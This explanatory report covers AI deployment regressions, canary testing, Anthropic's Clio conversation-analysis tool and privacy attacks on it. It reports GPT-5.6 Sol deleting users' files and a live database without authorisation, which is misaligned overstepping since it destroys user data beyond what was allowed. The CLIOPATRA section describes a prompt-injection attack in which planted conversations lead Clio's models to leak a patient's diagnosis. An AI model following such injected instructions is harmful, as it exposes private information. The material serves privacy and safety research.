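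*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* measured the effect of repeated testing with 100 simulated comparisons between identical versions. The Netflix researchers ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests set for a 5% false-alarm rate raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in simulated surveys when it applied an ordinary test after every ten respondents. The sequential version kept the false-alarm rate below 5%.

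Sequential tests achieve this by requiring stronger evidence at every check of the data. By the formulas in the Netflix paper, after 10,000 observations the margin of error around one version's results is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a test that allows only one check. Halving a margin takes roughly four times as much data, so small faults take longer to confirm. Large faults still show up quickly. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds, while the company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

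The paper also argues against comparing only averages. A new version can worsen the longest delays before a video starts without changing the average delay, and the longest delays matter most to people with slow connections. Claude's sticky routing similarly concentrated bad answers on some users while others noticed nothing.

### Why the checks passed

The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, enough for even a short canary to find it easily if each misrouted request had returned an error message. Instead, these requests returned ordinary-looking answers that were worse than they should have been. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a stray foreign word in a mathematical solution may not change the final answer, which may be all that a benchmark checks. Anthropic also says that it relied too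 heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong.

A fault like this is easy to miss in an average score. Suppose that Claude passes 80% of test questions on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before and after the fault reaches 0.8% | 80% and 79.92% | about 3.9 million |
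| All traffic, before and after the fault reaches 16% | 80% and 78.4% | about 10,100 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 80% and 70% | about 290 |

The third comparison needs far less data because it doesn't dilute the bad answers with good ones. But engineers would make it only if they already suspected that the type of server mattered.

Anthropic doesn't say which of the faulty changes went through a canary, or what the canary measured. Even a well-run canary on 5 August would have been unlikely to reveal how the routing fault would grow, because that growth came from a separate change to load balancing 24 days later. A company that uses canaries only for new models would not have run one on that change. Google says that most of its incidents follow a software release or a configuration change, so routine configuration changes are worth testing with a canary too.

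The faults also overlapped, which made comparison even harder. By 25 August the routing fault was already affecting the old version, so a control group would have contained it too. Google therefore recommends checking canaries against fixed standards as well as against the control group, and it strongly advises running only one canary at a time. The compiler error appeared only at certain batch sizes, and a canary with light traffic may not produce the same batches as a busy service.

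### Complaints came first, but were hard to read

Users noticed a problem before Anthropic's measurements showed one, but at first the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. With only 0.8% of requests affected, the fault may have added few complaints. The reports also contradicted each other, because symptoms differed by platform and many people were getting normal answers. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

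Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Analysing conversations in aggregate, without anyone reading them, could help show that answers are getting worse, but engineers usually need a specific example to debug an intermittent error.

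User reports also helped after the first repairs. Willison (2025) quoted a notice on 9 September in which Anthropic said it had resolved a fault affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Engineers later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same compiler error. On 12 September they rolled back the change for that model too, and Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The engineers also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they had been unable to reproduce the error there.

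Some users suspected Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save money. The company denied this, saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs supports the denial, but outsiders couldn't check the account against Anthropic's records.

Complaints can also rise when there is no single fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after users increasingly complained that it was getting worse. Neither its main usage figures nor the staff's own experience showed a decline. A dedicated team spent a week testing possible explanations and found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long conversations lost accuracy each time Codex summarised them to make room for more text. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer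 in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, so some of the change may have been in how they used it.

The OpenAI team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. Sorting complaints this way can reveal a rise on one group of servers even if the total looks normal. Anthropic lacked a clear way to make that kind of connection in August.

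### Anthropic's changes, and a repeat in 2026

Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient, and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems serving real users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

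The pattern recurred within six months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three overlapping changes, all in the software around the model. The API was unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change inside the product, but users disliked it, and the company reversed it on 7 April. Anthropic knew about the drop in intelligence when it chose to make the change, but misjudged how much users would mind.

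The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, which automated tests are unlikely to include, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

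By 14 April, Fortune had reported the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Two days later Anthropic released another harmful change, an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

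As in 2025, users noticed first, early reports looked like normal variation, and internal evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problem. The 2025 promise to test live systems was a sensible response to server faults, but tests of the API alone would have missed changes in Claude Code. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact public version, as OpenAI had done during its Codex investigation. It also promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it will add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. A soak period would help with the idle-session bug only if it lasted long enough for people to leave sessions and come back, and somebody measured what happened next.

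In July 2026, OpenAI also found problems after launching GPT-5.6 Sol and the ChatGPT Work product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, the company spent a day studying feedback and usage, then acknowledged that some workflows involving several agents had got worse. More seriously, two users publicly reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data, in one case a company's live database. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, OpenAI explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake, mostly when people had given it full access to their computers. In this case, testing had given some warning. OpenAI's safety report said that in simulations the new model took seriously unwanted actions, a category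 that includes unapproved deletion, more often than its predecessor.

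## Clio: analysing real conversations in aggregate

In August 2025, privacy rules kept Anthropic's engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. The company already had a tool for learning from conversations without reading them, called Clio ("Claude insights and observations"). Clio uses Claude models to sort a large sample of conversations into groups and describe each group. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for building Clio. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and benchmarks and red-teaming only look for problems that somebody has already thought of.

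### From one conversation to a map

Suppose the owner of Harbour Bakes, a bakery with three staff in a small fishing town, asks Claude for help with a letter. Her landlord wants to raise the rent by 30%, and she believes the lease forbids it. She and Claude exchange six messages, and the conversation is later included in a random sample of 100,000.

Clio first extracts "facets", which are attributes of each conversation. A simple program counts the messages. For other facets, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, such as which language it is in or what the user wants overall (for example, "to draft a letter disputing a rent increase on business premises").

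Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the baker's request ends up near a tenant's question about a deposit and far from a question about Python. Which texts count as similar depends on the question the analyst chose. If it had been about the user's tone, the baker's request might have ended up near one from an angry airline passenger.

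An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help abusers work out how much traffic they could send without forming a noticeable cluster.

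A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that the description captures what distinguishes the cluster. The baker's cluster might be called "Draft letters in disputes with landlords".

A sample of 100,000 conversations might produce 1,000 clusters, which is too many to browse, so Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best fit and renames the categories. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level, for example from 1,000 to 100 to 10. The landlord letters might belong to "Write formal letters about legal and financial problems", which might in turn belong to "Help with business writing".

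Analysts can explore the clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests Claude refused, and see which clusters are growing. An analyst might notice that conversations about landlord disputes have doubled since January, but would not learn that Harbour Bakes is involved in such a dispute.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for extracting facets. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need almost 1,700 hours.

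### Four layers of privacy

Clio has four safeguards to keep private information from analysts. First, the model that summarises each conversation is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Next, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, which would remove a cluster made up mostly of one person's messages. The model that names the clusters is also instructed to omit private information. Finally, a model reads the finished descriptions and removes any that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

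Tamkin and colleagues checked these layers with an automated auditor on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor, a Claude model, had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

If each cluster held about 100 conversations, as the cost estimate assumes, the 5,000 conversations produced only about 50 descriptions to check for the final result. By the 3/n rule, finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Clio's output is free text, so the researchers couldn't easily apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result.

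### How well it sorts conversations

The researchers tested the whole process on conversations whose subjects they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and write conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. The researchers repeated the test with harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, and also checked individual steps by hand on real conversations.

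| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 20 categories | 94% correct (guessing would give 5%) |
| Recovering harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic transcripts in 18 categories | 84% correct |
| Summaries | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Cluster membership | 5,904 assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |
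| Ratings of how concerning a conversation is | The same 200 conversations | Correlation of 0.84 with human ratings |

This is good evidence that Clio can sort common subjects, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. But each ordinary category made up about 5% of the transcripts, so the test doesn't show how well Clio would find a subject that makes up 0.01%. The test also used conversations written by Claude, and real users may be less clear about what they want.

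The lower score on harmful topics is a concern because those are the topics a safety team most needs to find. Tamkin and colleagues attribute it partly to Claude's evasiveness about these topics, which probably also made the synthetic transcripts worse. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

### What Clio contributed to safety

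Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to enforce its rules. This version drops two privacy layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the final check of the descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. A practical reason for the difference is that minimum cluster sizes would hide small groups of abusers. Anthropic tells users about this version in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a page on its privacy site.

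In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, according to the announcement that accompanied its paper *Clio* (2024). Many of the accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the cluster, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find a group of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed several of these operations, but Clio grouped their requests by meaning.

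Testing Claude on one request at a time could not have revealed the spam network, because each request was harmless. The abuse was visible only across accounts, and those accounts did not exist before release.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. It had red-teamed the feature but assumed it had missed some risks, so it also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped staff refine safeguards and act against some accounts. They don't give an example of a harm that red-teaming had missed, so it is hard to tell whether Clio revealed new risks or mostly confirmed what the earlier tests had found.

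Before the US elections that November, a model picked out conversations related to American politics and Clio clustered them. Anthropic was looking for disinformation and the impersonation of candidates, among other things. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also prohibit.

Clio's clearest corrections were to Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break the company's rules. Claude rated each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was r = 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50), and the two disagreed on many clusters.

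Some of those clusters were false positives. The classifiers flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Other clusters contained false negatives. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

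The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, but they sometimes differ from human ones, so some of these disagreements may be Claude's mistakes. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got what they asked for, because the model may have refused. Still, engineers can use the list to decide which kinds of conversation to add to their tests, including some that would have been difficult to guess, such as Dungeons & Dragons.

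### What Clio cannot find

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that something isn't happening, because a model may misread a conversation or an abuser may disguise one. They also acknowledge that it is poor at finding rare events. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of misuse that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about ten times. If clusters average 100 conversations, those ten would make up at most a tenth of an average cluster, and its name might describe only the other 90. A single extreme request is even easier to miss.

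Clio can't determine users' intentions either. Someone who asks how a lock works may be a locksmith or a burglar, and a careful burglar can spread the questions over several chatbots. Clio also can't measure what happens after a conversation ends. For example, it could count the letters to landlords that Claude drafts, but not the rent increases those letters prevent.

For these reasons, Anthropic treats a suspicious cluster as a lead for staff to investigate, and said in 2024 that it did not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's output. The published results also leave out business customers, who may use Claude quite differently.

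### Values and autonomy in real use

The first Clio studies mostly covered what people were doing. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used the same methods to study how Claude responded. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. A Claude model then listed the values expressed in each response, meaning any considerations about what is good or right that appeared to influence the response, such as thoroughness or harm prevention. This definition covers only what the text shows and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

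The study found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). Others depended heavily on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%, usually when the user wanted harmful or unethical content.

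Most of this confirmed that Claude was behaving as Anthropic had trained it to. Huang and colleagues do criticise existing tests of AI values, many of which borrow questionnaires from human psychology. They doubt that a model's extraversion score predicts much about its behaviour. This is a reason to write different tests, but it does not show that any particular test result was wrong.

The rarest values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were more revealing because they pointed to possible jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams. These values mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the sample, so a small test set could easily contain none of these prompts.

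The researchers also found that when a user expressed a value in a supportive exchange, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. They couldn't tell whether this mirroring was appropriate or sycophantic. OpenAI's thumbs-up counts had a similar weakness in April 2025, since they didn't distinguish appropriate responses from sycophantic ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to comparing a test with real use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes, although it had nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026.

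METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long Claude ran before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. A fast model could do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, so Anthropic's result doesn't show that METR's figure was too high. Anthropic does make the more cautious argument that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, METR's test may be accurate about what the model can do, but it doesn't describe how people use it.

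The study also found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. This increase does not necessarily mean that users grow complacent, because experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, and they may also be attempting harder tasks that need more correction. A test of the model alone could not have measured how users supervise it.

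Anthropic had a less complete view of agents that other companies build on its API. It examined 998,481 individual tool calls, in which a model runs code, sends a message or takes some other action. Claude judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Many of the riskiest actions appeared to come from customers' security evaluations, which Anthropic couldn't reliably separate from real use.

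### Outside researchers ask the questions

Until 2026, Anthropic's staff chose what to ask of this data. Anthropic (2026) then reported on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: METR, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University, and the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford. Each submitted questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and received only the resulting categories and counts. By the time of that report, Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights".

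The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Its agreements with them limited its review to privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people break its rules. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed or edited 1.8–3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards.

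Previous research had suggested that people mostly delegate unimportant work to AI and keep consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo, for themselves. The Stanford group found instead that more than half of the conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, often legal or financial ones. The earlier research studied people rather than testing a model, but the new finding is useful to testers, who need to know how serious a model's mistakes could be.

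The other two groups had only early results by August. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and friendly users may also draw warmer replies. METR compared the time coding tasks took with AI to Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without it, and found that newer models seemed to save more time. METR had already found that Claude's guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Its proposal resembled Anthropic's own analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, so outsiders will be able to compare their conclusions.

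Nobody in the pilot could read the Claude conversations, so the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing. The same kind of distribution shift affects tests of models. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

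Its guidance to the groups describes other errors. If Claude is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one, however trivial. The instructions for naming clusters favour clear descriptions of harm, so a reply that merely agrees with the user can end up under "uncritical sycophancy". About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster. Running the tool twice on the same data also produces different clusters.

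Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is. To measure that, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and reading the clusters for examples of each category. It also warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about a conversation's topic. They don't cover questions about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which are most likely to reveal problems that testing missed.

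The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August, after legal reviews, trial runs and a manual check of every cluster. Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the published data, and they failed.

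## Attacks on Clio, formal privacy guarantees and the 2026 dispute over keeping logs

The specialists from Imperial College London searched for users in summaries that Clio had already produced. A more determined attacker could plant conversations before Clio runs so that the summaries expose a user. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this attack on a local copy of Clio rather than the live system.

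### Recovering a diagnosis from a summary

The researchers took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and added an invented one that mentioned a patient's age, sex, symptoms and disease. They did this for 100 invented patients. The attacker knows the patient's age, sex and one symptom, details a neighbour might know, and tries to work out which disease on a list of possible ones the patient has.

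To do so, the attacker sends the chatbot many messages that resemble what the target probably wrote. The messages also contain instructions aimed at the models inside Clio, a technique known as prompt injection. If the resemblance is close enough, Clio puts the messages in the same cluster as the target's conversation, and the instructions lead the model that describes the cluster to mention the disease.

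Clio's minimum cluster size is meant to protect users, but this attack exploits it. Suppose Clio discards any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, and the attacker plants 49. If the target's conversation isn't grouped with them, the cluster is too small and Clio discards it. If a matching description appears, the target's conversation is probably in the cluster. The attacker can therefore guess only when there is a description to read.

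| Models running the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attack named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of open models. Anthropic runs Clio on Claude models and wrote its prompts for them, so the 17% figure better reflects the real system. An AI model given only the age, sex, symptom and list of diseases guessed correctly for 22% of patients, but nothing indicated which guesses were right. Seventeen correct answers out of 17 would be weak evidence of near-perfect precision on their own, but in a later round, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack named 163 diseases across the four model families without a mistake.

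The attack works less often on larger datasets, because the planted messages are less likely to end up with the target. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it recovered the disease for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is two patients out of 100, too few to predict the result for the 250,000 conversations in each of Anthropic's outside studies. Recovering even two patients' diseases is still a failure by the usual standard for privacy, which has to hold for every user.

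The main experiments always include the target's conversation in the data, but sampling would make the attack harder. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample. The target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many the attacker planted. Somebody who discusses an illness with Claude every day would be easier to target, because any of those conversations could be sampled.

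Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's final safeguard, an auditor model that checks finished descriptions, in isolation. It flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating. It classed age and sex as common demographic information and reported no names or addresses. But somebody who knows a 47-year-old man with a particular set of symptoms may easily recognise him from such a description. The 98% accuracy that Anthropic measured for the auditor in 2024 therefore gives little assurance that it would catch this kind of leak.

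A human reviewer might spot such descriptions, so the researchers built a version that disguised them as routine requests. With Claude models, it worked for 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. They also tried the method on programmers' conversations and recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100. That result is less convincing because each invented programmer had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably helped keep it in Clio's summary.

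### The audit and the argument over the attacker

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. According to their paper, the company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and was considering better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough, since an attacker can adapt the planted messages to get past them.

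In August 2026 Anthropic published its account of the Imperial audit. The auditors received the clusters from the three outside studies, $1,000 in Claude credits and a threat model listing the harms and attackers Anthropic wants to guard against. They identified no users, but they traced one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach because it revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. But it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and change how Clio writes descriptions.

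Anthropic's threat model treats it as a harm if an attacker learns that a particular person has a serious illness, so the disagreement is mostly about who might attack. Anthropic assumes the attacker is an outsider working from published data. It judged planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates, which Anthropic publishes only afterwards, and the messages would have to be randomly sampled and then pass automated and human review. It also considered a malicious researcher, but researchers don't run the queries themselves, and Anthropic's staff review each study's design.

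Annamalai and colleagues reply that these two attackers could be the same person. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, could know the question in advance and plant conversations to suit it. They also point out that Anthropic has reported malicious groups sending Claude enormous numbers of messages.

The audit can't settle this, because the auditors received finished clusters and had no chance to plant anything. Their failure to find a user is reasonable evidence that someone who only reads the published data won't find one either, but it is little evidence about an attacker who shapes the data beforehand. Anthropic could test that kind of attack directly by letting auditors plant conversations from invented patients during a live study.

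Summaries can also leak private information without an attack. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. These "canaries" are unrelated to canary releases. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries exposed at least one canary. After Mehta dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched certain patterns, none did.

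Neither figure is a good estimate for Clio, which is designed to paraphrase. The perfect score after the repairs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the deletion patterns included the canaries' own format. Mehta notes that such patterns would miss a description like "the developer from Palo Alto" who announced a start-up on a certain day. The repairs also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The missing clusters held only about 7% of the canaries, which suggests that they were small. A new kind of misuse would probably start out in a small cluster too, so the repairs could hide it.

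### What differential privacy promises

Removing names and small groups doesn't stop a published result from depending on one person. In an example from Anthropic's threat model, a cluster has 100 conversations, and a table lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. A reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the table leaves that category out.

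Differential privacy limits this dependence directly. Let M be a program that turns conversations into published results, with some randomness built in. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by a single conversation. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with your conversation included as without it. δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as 1 in 100,000, for cases in which that limit fails.

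The table shows what this means for an observer who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that your conversation is in the data. It assumes that δ is zero.

| ε | A result can become more likely by a factor of at most | The observer's 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 25 | about 72 billion | practically 100% |

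These limits hold no matter what else the observer knows or how many conversations they have planted. Programs usually achieve them by adding random noise to counts. If Clio added noise to each cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum, an attacker who had planted 49 conversations could no longer tell from the fact that the cluster appeared whether it included the target's conversation.

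### How Urania applies it

Clio publishes free text, which is hard to add noise to. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building each summary from keywords. The system, developed at Google Research, turns conversations into embeddings as Clio does, but finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.

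A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone, so an instruction hidden in one conversation cannot make it reveal another.

Each noisy step uses up some privacy, and their ε values add up. If finding the centres, estimating the sizes and counting the keywords each have ε = 1, the whole system has ε = 3. Unlike most of Clio's safeguards, the guarantee doesn't depend on any model following its instructions.

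Urania's privacy guarantee reduces detail, especially about rare subjects. Since one conversation can add five keywords, the noise added to the keyword counts has to be large enough to hide a change of five. At ε = 1, standard noise of this kind would typically move each count by about seven. That hardly matters for a keyword with a count of 500, but one with a count of six could easily lose its place to a keyword that no conversation contained. Some empty clusters also pass the size check because of noise, and Urania describes them with random keywords.

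Urania's fixed list is also a limitation. Clio revealed the false alarms about Dungeons & Dragons, but Urania could have done so only if its list had included a suitable word. Liu and colleagues can build the list from the private conversations, with noise added, or add new terms to a list built from public data, but a subject still has to be fairly common to be included.

Liu and colleagues think their system, Urania, balances privacy and usefulness well, and describe it as a first step. Annamalai and colleagues say the summaries become substantially worse on several measures, including how many topics they cover, even when the privacy setting is weak. Kairouz is an author of both papers, so this criticism comes partly from one of Urania's developers. The comparison was with a simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code.

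Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. With Qwen, all the answers were still correct at ε = 50. Both settings are much weaker than anyone should use in practice, and the formal limit at ε = 25 is almost meaningless, as the table shows. The noise could still spoil about half the answers in the Claude test at ε = 25 because the limit describes the worst case, and a particular attack may do less well.

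Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but many people have more than one. For somebody with ten in the data, ε = 1 becomes ε = 10 in the worst case. The guarantee also applies only to what the company publishes. A model still has to read the original conversations, and the company has to store them during that time.

### The dispute over retained conversations

Many business customers don't want an AI company to keep their conversations. Under zero data retention, the company deletes prompts and responses once it has processed them. Existing safety systems could check each request as it arrived, but a cyberattack may consist of several requests that look like ordinary research when read separately, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains.

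In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all conversations with its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days to detect such attacks. It promised not to train models on these conversations. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, particularly if competitors didn't follow. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company had no such rule for the latest version of Opus.

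OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the system is designed to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research. It is also designed to detect an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

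Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The table compares it with the June rule and OpenAI's system.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are | With Anthropic, for 30 days | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud storage, for 30 days, under the customer's keys |
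| What looks for misuse | Anthropic's safety monitoring | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs |
| What the AI company learns | It holds the conversations and can investigate them | The type and severity of a suspected problem | That there is an alert, without the related data |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, who may share evidence with OpenAI | The customer |

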